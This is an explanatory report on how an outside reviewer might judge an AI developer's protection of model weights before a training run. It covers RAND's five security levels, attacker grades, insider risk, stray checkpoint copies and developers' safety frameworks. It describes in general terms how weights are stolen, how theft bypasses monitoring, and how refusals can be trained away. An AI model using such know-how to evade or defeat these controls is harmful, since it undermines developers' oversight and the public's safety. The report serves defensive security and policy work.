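# Assessing an AI developer's security for model weights before a training run begins

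## What a security review before training has to decide

In a security review before training, an independent reviewer, such as a government agency or an auditor, judges whether an AI developer can stop thieves from copying a model that does not exist yet. The developer has to protect the files that contain the model's weights. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, turns text into more text through a very long series of multiplications, and its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. To produce them, the developer runs enormous amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips, usually for weeks or months, while a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. This process is called the training run. Nearly everything the model can do ends up in the weights, so anyone who copies them has a copy of the model.

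Chips fail during a long training run, so developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and restart from the latest one after a crash. An early checkpoint is close to worthless. But a thief has no reason to wait for the finished model, because a checkpoint from the last weeks of the run has most of its ability and usually predates the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests.

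### Why nobody can undo a theft

Model weights are worth stealing because a model costs far more to train than to run. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output from a stolen copy. These figures are old, and training costs were already rising fast at the time.

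Stealing the weights also lets a thief avoid the developer's safeguards. A company that offers a model over the internet can monitor what people ask it and cut off those who misuse it. In the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, explained that this monitoring no longer works once someone runs the weights on their own machines. A short round of further training can also remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

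The developer cannot get leaked weights back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice for months, and by then the weights may have been copied again. When RAND wrote its report, it knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited news reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

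When Rodriguez asked Nevo whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation comes out, Nevo said it depends on what the thief wants. In a contest between countries the advantage fades, though a theft might still be worth years of progress. If someone could use the model to do something terrible, the arrival of a better one a few months later makes no difference. A reviewer therefore has to ask how long a stolen model would stay dangerous, which may be much longer than it stays the best on the market.

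This section concerns closed weights, which the developer intends to keep private. RAND notes that guarding particular copies is pointless once a developer publishes a model, and *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise notes that the developer loses control at that point. The review considers theft by people and organisations: criminals, competitors, intelligence services and employees. A model that copied itself out of its developer's computers would be a separate problem, as is distillation, in which someone trains a second model on the first one's answers without obtaining its weights.

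Developers have other secrets, such as their training data and the model's architecture (its structure before training). RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many researchers need to know it. Weights take up terabytes, and most people who use them never need to read the whole file.

### Why the review comes before the run

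A security review has to decide how well to protect a model before training begins, because valuable checkpoints will have been on the developer's servers for weeks by the time training ends and someone can test what the model does.

Arranging protection for the weights also takes longer than the training run. In 2024, RAND listed measures it considered urgent, including gathering all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, reducing the number of people who can reach them, setting up a programme against disloyal or coerced insiders, and hiring outside specialists to attempt realistic attacks. It judged most of these feasible within about a year if a company made them a priority. Stopping the most capable attackers would require further measures, including completely isolated networks and special hardware that holds the weights and releases only the model's answers. RAND suggested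 allowing perhaps five years for these. A developer that began either programme on the first day of training would normally finish the run before the protections were ready. It also could not properly construct a hardened building or check its engineers' backgrounds in that time.

About half of RAND's five years has passed. A reviewer should not assume that the work is half done, because RAND doubted that companies would start on the harder measures without outside pressure.

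The reviewer also has a stronger bargaining position before the run, when the remedy for a serious gap is a delay. If the reviewer finds the same gap halfway through, the developer must either leave very expensive chips idle or keep saving checkpoints somewhere it knows is poorly secured, and most companies would probably keep going. But nobody can test the model before the run, so an early review has to rely on a forecast.

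### Five steps from forecast to verdict

The reviewer's reasoning runs through five questions, and each answer sets up the next.

1. What will the model be able to do, and could an attacker get the same abilities elsewhere?
2. Who would want to steal a model like that, and how skilled and well funded are they?
3. What protection would stop those attackers?
4. What protection does the developer plan to have in place when training starts and for every checkpoint after that?
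5. What evidence is there that the developer will carry out the plan?

In his interview, Nevo imagined a chief executive who is 98% sure of each of 50 employees and lets all 50 read the weights. If each employee decides independently, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 98% is only an illustration, and a shared grievance or an organised bribery campaign would mean that the decisions aren't independent. The example is still good enough to trace how one wrong answer in the review affects the answers that depend on it.

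Suppose a developer plans to let ten people read the weights, and each independently has a 98% chance of not leaking them. The chance of a leak is then about 18%. A reviewer might accept this risk because the developer will also have alarms that go off when someone moves a large file.

Suppose the forecast was wrong. Everyone expected a decent coding assistant, but the model turns out to be good at breaking into power companies' networks. A foreign intelligence service starts offering employees money and threatening them, and confidence in each employee drops to 95%. With the same ten people and the same plan, the chance of a leak is now 40%. A reviewer who forecasts the abilities correctly but forgets that intelligence services recruit insiders will make the same mistake at the second step. At the third, the reviewer might accept the 18% risk because of alarms that don't go off when a patient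 thief copies the weights in small pieces. At the fourth, the plan might cover ten researchers but leave out the 40 engineers who maintain the storage, which brings back Nevo's 50 people and his two-in-three chance of a leak. At the fifth, the plan might be fine on paper, but if nobody trims the access list before the run begins, the chance is again two in three.

Care at the other four steps can't make up for the mistake in any of these cases. Even excellent evidence that a developer will carry out a plan against ordinary criminals is worth little if the attacker turns out to be a state. A reviewer who overrates the model also does harm, by making the developer wait and pay for defences it doesn't need.

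### Who reviews weight security now

The developer mostly decides for itself whether its security is good enough to start training. According to *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal, companies still decide which models are dangerous and how much protection is enough. In the United States, no federal rule requires a developer to get its security approved before training.

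An outside review can be voluntary, required by contract or required by law. A developer can refuse a voluntary review without consequence. If it refuses one required by contract, it may lose that business, and if it refuses one required by law, it faces a penalty or has to stop.

The main federal measure, Executive Order 14409, is voluntary. President Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to build a classified set of tests of how capable AI models are in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development is covered. It may also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days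 before other trusted partners get it, and may help choose those partners. The order creates no duty to protect weights. Its references to "cybersecurity" and "insider-risk" are conditions on the access that the government receives. Under another clause, this part of the order cannot be read to authorize compulsory licensing or preclearance for developing or releasing models.

So the order bears mainly on the first of the five questions, what a model can do, and even there it helps a reviewer little. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified threshold with the EU AI Act, whose criteria are public. An auditor without a security clearance cannot plan around a threshold they cannot see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard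 and applies it, with no outside party to catch mistakes, and proposes federally funded research centres as independent assessors. As Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) pointed out, the administration had still not published the framework for developers in mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered. Open-weight models from US companies are reportedly exempt (Hess, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, 2026).

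Several critics think "voluntary" is the wrong word, given what happened next. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could have access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recounts that Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models worldwide and also shut out its own foreign employees. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In the meantime, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, says these events prove that companies now need permission to release a model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

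The critics are probably right about release, because a company that watched Anthropic lose access to its own products for over two weeks will think hard before it declines a request. But the dispute is about finished models. Even on the critics' account, the government steps in after training and reacts to what the model can do, and no developer has to show how it stored the weights before then. The Commerce letter does establish that the government can use export law to decide which of a developer's employees may use a model. A government that wanted a say in weight security could start with that power.

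Contracts offer another route, at least with developers that sell to the government. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, the president told national security agencies to test the AI systems they adopt, including for confidentiality, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. Those powers cover systems that the government buys, which may not include the next model in training. The provision closest to weight security is again voluntary. Agencies were to form partnerships with "willing" companies within 120 days, which could include threat intelligence, joint exercises in attacking AI systems, staff vetting and better protection for data centres. A developer that wants a serious outside opinion before a run could ask for one this way, but no developer has to take part.

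Compulsory review would need a firmer legal basis. A separate article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing scheme by order alone, without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced in July, would move in that direction. It would require independent audits and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that by 17 September eleven AI bills had cleared committee and none had reached the House floor. New York and California have passed their own frontier-model laws, which matter here mainly for what developers state about their safeguards.

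Outsiders sometimes examine developers' security. On 4 December 2026, EconoTimes relayed an account of security reviews that placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below level three on a five-level scale (*Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports*). Those reviews covered systems the companies had already built.

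## The five security levels and the attackers they are meant to stop

The best-known scale for grading the protection of model weights comes from RAND's 2024 report. It has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the kind of attacker it is meant to stop. A system is at SL3, for example, if it can probably stop a professional criminal gang or a disloyal employee. The scale's usefulness depends on how accurately it describes those attackers and what would stop them, so a reviewer needs to know where both descriptions came from.

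### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security. Six worked on information security in the national security parts of government, six were prominent in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked in leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats.

With their help, the team sorted attacks into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It then listed 38 ways to get at weights, called attack vectors, in nine categories. Some categories are familiar IT threats, such as running unauthorised code and stealing passwords. Others cover physical break-ins, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or blackmailing staff. One covers attacks that work only on AI systems, such as reconstructing a model from its answers.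 RAND included a vector if it found that someone had used it successfully in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for attacks that had never become public.

The experts then scored how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is an estimate of the chance that a single operation could succeed with the attack against an average tech company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if it doesn't obtain them by itself. Experts gave first estimates, commented on draft scores and then debated them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published scores are closer to a summary of opinion than to an average. RAND set aside an expert's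 view when the evidence contradicted it, for instance when someone called an attack infeasible for a type of attacker that had already carried it out several times.

RAND used the scores as a rough guide to where each protection belongs. If a vector scores above 1 for a grade of attacker, the level meant to stop that attacker needs a defence against that vector. Eight vectors score 1 for OC1 to OC3 and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5, so defences against them first appear at SL4 or SL5. RAND then adjusted the lists in further rounds with the experts, because protections affect one another and a sensible defence has some redundancy.

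### Five grades of attacker

The definitions of the grades, which Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, reprint from the 2024 report, come down to this:

| Grade | People | Time | Budget | Head start | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional skill | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
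| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million (an insider has far less) | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's existing access | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
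| OC4 | 100, with skills that include spying and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

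The grades describe operations, and one organisation can run operations of several grades. A skilled hacker group counts as OC2 when it makes opportunistic attacks on many companies and as OC3 when it spends months on one. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a single OC5 operation may cost as much as 100 OC4 operations. A developer therefore faces an OC5 operation only if some government wants its weights more than almost anything else.

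These budgets can be compared with the price of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. RAND found them on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each. An OC2 attacker would spend its whole budget on one of the cheapest. An OC3 group couldn't afford one of the most expensive, while an OC4 operation could buy four. Market prices understate what states can do, though, because states stockpile these flaws and reuse them, which makes each further operation cheap. Chinese law requires people to report such flaws to the government before they tell the software's maker.

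OC3 differs from the other attacker categories because it combines crime syndicates with insiders. An employee may have no money or hacking skill but is already inside the organization. RAND grouped the two because defending against one costs about as much as defending against the other, and its recommendations for SL3 include measures for both. The step from SL2 to SL3 is therefore bigger than it looks. SL2 doesn't cover insiders at all, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

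Each security level is meant to stop the attacker category with the same number. An SL1 system can probably stop amateurs, an SL2 system most opportunistic professionals, an SL3 system syndicates and insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by the leading cyber powers. For SL5, RAND says only that a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states. This caution makes sense because testing the claim would require an attack costing a billion dollars, which nobody is going to fund.

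### What changes between SL3 and SL5

For each level, RAND's benchmark lists the minimum protections it would expect. Each benchmark includes the ones below it. SL1 and SL2 consist mostly of things a well-run technology company should do anyway, such as installing updates quickly, encrypting files and having outsiders test its defences. At SL2, the weights are also kept on servers and off laptops.

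At SL3, almost nobody can open the weight files and copy them. The weights are stored in a few central places, and staff work with them through software that makes copying difficult. One version lets researchers run any code on the server but limits the output, for example to less than 1% of the model's size per year. RAND's benchmark allows 100 people this kind of access, 50 people direct access on an isolated network, and 20 people the power to make copies. The developer also pays an elite outside team to try to steal the weights, and gives it the source code and working employee logins.

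At SL4, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and it requires dedicated hardware to enforce the limit on output. The processors use confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. The company bans personal devices near the machines, audits the code inside the hardware it uses, occasionally tests its employees' integrity and vets its investors. Its security team has the authority to refuse compromises that other departments want.

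At SL5, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection, except when the model is serving users. Someone supervises every person who goes near the weights, however senior or trusted. Software and hardware come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and the people who handle sensitive material get personal protection. Engineers may not plug in an outside device, even to repair a critical system. In 2024 RAND judged that no developer could reach this level yet, and that developers would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

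The number of independent layers of defence also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND argues that states have so many zero-days and other methods unknown to the public that a defender has to expect some layers to fail. In a made-up example, an attacker with a 50% chance of getting through any one layer has a 25% chance of getting through two, about 6% for four, and about 0.4% for eight. For a better attacker with an 80% chance against each layer, the figures are 64%, 41% and 17%, so eight layers hold off this attacker about as well as two or three hold off the weaker one.

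This arithmetic depends on the layers being independent, and they often aren't. Experts told RAND that even in systems with many layers, a few people in operations or the legal department may have "break glass" access for emergencies, sometimes including all the encryption keys. A thief who takes over one of those accounts gets through several layers at once.

### Why strength in one place doesn't make up for weakness in another

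Layers of defense help because a thief has to get through all of them, but a thief needs only one of the nine categories of attack to work. For example, flawless software would not stop a thief who bribes an administrator. RAND therefore warns that extra investment against one category does not compensate for a gap in another.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the nine categories gives an attacker an independent 2% chance of success. The total chance of theft is then about 17%. If the chance in one category rises to 60%, the total rises to 66%, and halving the chance in each of the other eight only lowers it to 63%. Returning the weak category to 2% brings the total back to 17%.

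One of the 38 vectors is an additional, less secure copy of the weights, which a training run can easily produce. For example, a developer might be about to train a model whose weights will take up one terabyte. The developer's main store meets the SL4 benchmark, and every checkpoint will go there. But training runs crash, and the engineers who investigate crashes find the restricted software slow to work with, so they plan to copy recent checkpoints to an ordinary company server as well. That server meets SL2. It is encrypted and monitored, and staff can only log in with a physical security key.

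If the main store lets out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour, a rate RAND gives as an example, copying the whole model would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a thief could make do with a tenth of the data or less, since heavily compressed weights still work fairly well and part of a model might be enough. Copying a tenth would still take more than 28 years. The ordinary server could send out the entire file in a little over two hours over a normal one-gigabit connection.

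One of the crash engineers could do this, as could criminals who got hold of that engineer's laptop and key. Both belong to OC3, which SL2 is not designed to stop, so one unhappy employee could still steal the model even though the developer has paid for a defence against a hundred-person state operation.

Averaging the category scores would hide the problem, because eight categories at SL4 and one at SL2 average 3.8, which looks close to SL4. This developer lets employees make extra copies, which SL3 prohibits, so it hasn't reached SL3, let alone SL4, which includes everything in SL3. The model should be graded SL2, the level of its worst-protected copy.

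RAND names leftover checkpoints and researchers' "temporary" copies as typical cases, and the security team may not know they exist. Uber once lost user data this way, when attackers found backups in a less secure part of its systems. The problem is easy to fix before a run. The reviewer can ask for a list of every place where the training software will write a checkpoint, including backups and debugging tools, and the developer can remove the extra server from the plan. The engineers may well want it back later, because much popular software for debugging models needs full access to the weights.

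### Where the experts disagreed

The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2. At SL3 they disagreed over details, with some wanting slightly more protection and others slightly less. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some told RAND that the SL3 benchmark was already enough to stop every attacker, including states, which would make everything above SL3 a waste of money. Others said that no system could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation, which would make SL5 unattainable.

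Secrecy probably explains part of this. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the most advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so people with and without security clearances were reasoning from different evidence. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split at a 2025 workshop. Some participants from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that measures like soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the cost, while most participants from intelligence thought them essential against states. The intelligence participants have presumably seen more of the relevant attacks, which is a reason to favor their view, but outsiders can't check what they saw.

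RAND's experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls drastically, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. The SL3 limits of 100, 50 and 20 people look like a compromise. Distinguishing between kinds of access resolves part of the disagreement, because a researcher who can only get small amounts of data out of the server can't take the whole file. RAND likewise notes that restrictive software lets a developer (for the same risk) have more people working with the weights. A reviewer therefore learns little from a single headcount.

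Experts also disagreed about the limits on output. Some considered them an extremely useful way to prevent theft that would barely affect legitimate work. Others said they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use. This disagreement is more worrying than the one about headcount, because RAND's higher levels and later designs for SL5 rely heavily on output limits.

The experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a benchmark than on which matter most. If a developer has put in place 80% of the SL4 list, for example, a reviewer can't tell from the benchmark whether the missing 20% is trivial or critical.

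### Why a completed checklist doesn't prove a level

RAND calls its levels and benchmarks "a rough tool" and says they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Each level is defined by whether the attacker fails, but the benchmarks only list ways to achieve that. A developer might stop the attacker by other means, or adopt every item on the list and still lose the weights. A company that falls well short of the SL3 list across the board is therefore probably not at SL3, but meeting every item is much weaker evidence that a company is at that level.

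Ticking an item on a checklist shows little about how well the measure has been implemented. "Completely isolated network", for example, is a single item at SL5. US agencies run classified networks that should have no contact with the internet, and they test automatically whether that is true. One expert told RAND that unintended communication turned up about 300 times a year. Those networks would have passed any checklist with only a yes-or-no question about isolation.

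The list is also bound to be incomplete, as any public list would be. RAND assumes that capable attackers use methods that defenders haven't thought of, and OC5 attackers are by definition years ahead of public knowledge. There is precedent for this. Researchers published a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis in the late 1980s, but IBM had found it by 1974, and the National Security Agency already knew about it then.

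Another limitation is that the feasibility scores date from 2024. RAND grades attackers by how many people they have and how many months they spend, but it also expected AI to make some attacks easier. It thought personalised phishing emails would be among the first, because language models were already automating them. As attacks get easier, ten criminals can do work that once took many more, so a system built to the 2024 benchmark for SL3 will stop fewer OC3 attackers than it did when RAND wrote the list.

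Even a correctly rated system can be breached, because the rating describes the odds against a single attack and a valuable model will attract more than one. If an SL4 system stops 95% of OC4 operations and faces ten of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%, assuming they are independent.

### Turning the top level into a standard

Others have since tried to turn parts of the scale into something that engineers can build and auditors can check. The most ambitious attempt so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) at the SL5 Task Force. This non-profit started in March 2025 and works with security staff from AI developers, government specialists and data centre companies. They want to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a developer can put it in place within six months of deciding it needs it. They don't expect developers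 to adopt it immediately.

The document, version 0.1 from March 2026, is an overlay, a set of additions to a catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Many entries in the catalogue have blanks for each organisation to fill in. For instance, one requires two people to approve certain commands but doesn't specify which commands. The overlay directs developers to concentrate on operations that involve the weights or their encryption keys, and requires one of the two people to come from the most thoroughly vetted tier of staff. High-security organisations commonly use the catalogue already, so this format makes it easy to see what SL5 would add.

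The design disconnects the entire network for training and internal use from the outside world. Within that network, the weights are kept in even more isolated "Weight Enclaves", where only tested and signed code can run and hardware limits how fast data can leave. Each enclave has to fit inside one facility. People carry anything too large for the limit between sites on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may rule out training a single model across several sites, which some developers might want to do. They also base the buildings on the rules for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive secrets.

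Some of the requirements concern the chips. Chip makers must include the security features before they finalise a design, so a developer has to ask for them years ahead. Current chips don't meet these requirements. For example, the memory protection in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relies on a separate processor, and commercial makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks.

The draft covers only the measures that take longest to arrange, so a reviewer should treat it as a guide to early decisions. Later versions will have to add most of the ordinary controls. The draft gives no figure for the limit on outgoing data, and it leaves open whether a private company's background checks can ever be good enough without government help. It also lets the company's own chief security officer or site manager certify its buildings, but leaves open whether that provides meaningful assurance.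 A developer that fully follows version 0.1 has made a serious start on SL5 but can't yet claim to have reached it.

The draft is mainly for a company whose models do AI research internally, so it avoids having to protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, which RAND considered infeasible in 2024. A later RAND design, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, covers how to protect trained models while they are running. It uses data diodes, devices that let information flow in only one direction, and accepts the drawbacks of limited connectivity and fixed software.

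NIST is writing its own overlays. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project will cover specific components such as model weights, and one of its five proposed overlays is for AI developers. (NIST replaced "AI" in the project's name in October 2026 to comply with an executive order that tells federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead.) NIST published a concept paper in August 2025 and an outline of the overlay for predictive AI in January 2026, though a reviewer of weight security would want a different overlay first. NIST describes the overlays as a voluntary starting point. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a separate draft from July 2026, examines the threats to AI data centres by comparing the centres with older supercomputing systems, and offers basic recommendations.

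### The same scale for the training recipe

Before a training run, there are no weights to steal, but much of the know-how for producing them already exists. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. These insights are very valuable. According to the report, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

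The study drew on 20 experts, kept the five grades of attacker and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including reading over someone's shoulder and drawing an employee into conversation, since a researcher can give away an important idea at a party. Experts thought that even OC1 amateurs could exploit some weak points, such as exposed passwords and careless former employees.

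Because ideas are spread across people, documents and code, the main defence is to divide them up so that few people know everything. At level 2, staff informally limit sensitive research to those who need it. Level 3 adds formal compartments with access lists. By level 5, nobody can belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments, and researchers may have to live on site. These restrictions would be hard on researchers and would hinder their work, which often depends on combining ideas from different areas. The experts disagreed about when the restrictions would be worth it.

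A developer can have one security level for its weights and another for its insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 on weights and level 2 on insights because it thinks thieves are more likely to target the weights. Stolen weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so protecting the insights also requires suitable protection for the weights. When a developer says it is at "level 4", the reviewer should ask whether it means its weights or its insights.

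## Choosing a security level for a model that does not exist yet

Before a training run, a reviewer has to choose a security level based on a guess about what the model will be able to do. The largest developers have published rules that link a model's abilities to the security it should have, and a reviewer can borrow from them. But these rules mostly cover how a developer should respond after testing a model, and by then it may be too late to build the necessary protections.

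### From an ability to a level

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets rules for Google DeepMind's models, gives the most explicit reasoning for choosing security levels. Google works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, defines the minimum abilities it would need, and recommends a security level for a model with those abilities.

For a model that would help people with modest resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-funded criminals. Google accepts that a leak could be highly damaging, but argues that the people who would gain most from such a model probably couldn't carry out an OC3 theft. It recommends the same level for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. States might want such a model, but defenders could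 use AI to adapt after a theft, so Google thinks stronger security is probably not worth the "costs to innovation".

Google recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially sped up AI progress. It recommends SL4 for one that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost, because a thief with enough computing power could use it to build far more capable systems.

Some of this reasoning is shaky. A terrorist group that can't break into Google could still buy the weights from a criminal gang that stole them. Defenders can't adapt to a theft that nobody has noticed. It is also unclear how far 2+ falls short of SL3, since insiders and well-funded criminals are the attackers that define SL3. Google hints only that SL3 may add measures to stop anyone from reaching the weights alone.

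A reviewer would also have to reword the SL3 trigger, which describes a model that people have already used to speed up AI development. Before training, the trigger has to be based on how likely the model is to speed up AI development.

### What the developers' rules require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version 3.4) separates what the company promises from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If a model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to keep its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections or something better. The ASL scale is Anthropic's own, not RAND's. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop. It argued that the danger came from many people using an unguarded model, which was more likely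 to result from a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the safeguards) than from theft.

Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry for models that could help a well-funded team create new weapons of this kind, or that could automate AI research. Its own promises are weaker. For models that could help create such weapons, it will apply at least ASL-3 protections. For models that could automate AI research, it will fund ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers and keep logs of all its critical AI development work.

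OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In the cyber category, a model is High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs security controls that meet OpenAI's High standard during development. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified the Critical standard. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also noted that the response to a Critical model was still unspecified.

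OpenAI has a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which lists measures such as encryption, approval by several people and limits on how fast anyone can read the weights. It doesn't name a RAND level, so its rules are hard to compare with Google's.

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code asks each developer to set a security goal stating which attackers its protections should stop, but it doesn't prescribe a RAND level. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is a template for developers that want to follow the Code. In one of its examples, a developer must meet the SL3 goal before it develops a model that could carry out damaging cyberattacks on its own. METR suggests testing for this ability with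 hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours, and setting the threshold at solving half of them. METR warns that its examples may not be sufficient.

| Rules | Trigger | Protection | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | For as long as it has such models |
| Anthropic | Help with new weapons | At least ASL-3 (recommends about SL4 for the industry) | No fixed point |
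| Anthropic | Automated AI research | Security research and logging (recommends about SL4 for the industry) | No fixed point, but delays in some conditions |
| OpenAI | High | OpenAI's High standard | During development |
| OpenAI | Critical | OpenAI's Critical standard | Development stops until OpenAI has specified it |
| Google | Weapons, cyberattacks or mass manipulation | SL2+ | After a finding, for further development or release |
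| Google | Faster or automated AI research | SL3 or SL4 | After a finding, for further development or release |
| METR's example for the EU Code | Independent cyberattacks | SL3 goal | Before development |

Only METR's example requires protection before the model exists. Google sets "alert thresholds", which should warn it before a model reaches a dangerous level, but it may choose the specific protections only once the model gets there. It can also accept a lower security level than it recommends if it judges its existing security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, each could justify weak security by citing the weak security of the others.

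### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

Anthropic used to have a rule that would have suited a review before training. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. The research organisation GovAI points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now recommends to the industry some of what it had previously promised to do by itself.

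Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on every developer, so if one pauses to improve its protections while the rest carry on, the least careful companies set the pace of development and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for. It also cited RAND's view that a company needs help from national security agencies to achieve robust protection against states. A promise to reach that level alone might therefore have required an indefinite pause.

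Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that can automate AI research. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. It says it would also strongly consider pausing in other cases.

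These conditions don't cover the situation that seems most likely, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor or unknown security. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to tell whether a condition applies. The new promise mostly lapses when keeping it would be hard, which is when the old one mattered most. It may also weaken the pressure on rivals, who can no longer expect Anthropic to embarrass them by stopping.

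In the new policy's defence, a promise that a company expects to break is worth little, and the policy adds some checks. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that rivals are no safer, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. These checks help hold the company to account, but a reviewer shouldn't read the policy as an assurance that Anthropic will stop a run when security falls short. To get that assurance, the reviewer would have to make stopping a condition of approval.

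### When the forecast is wrong

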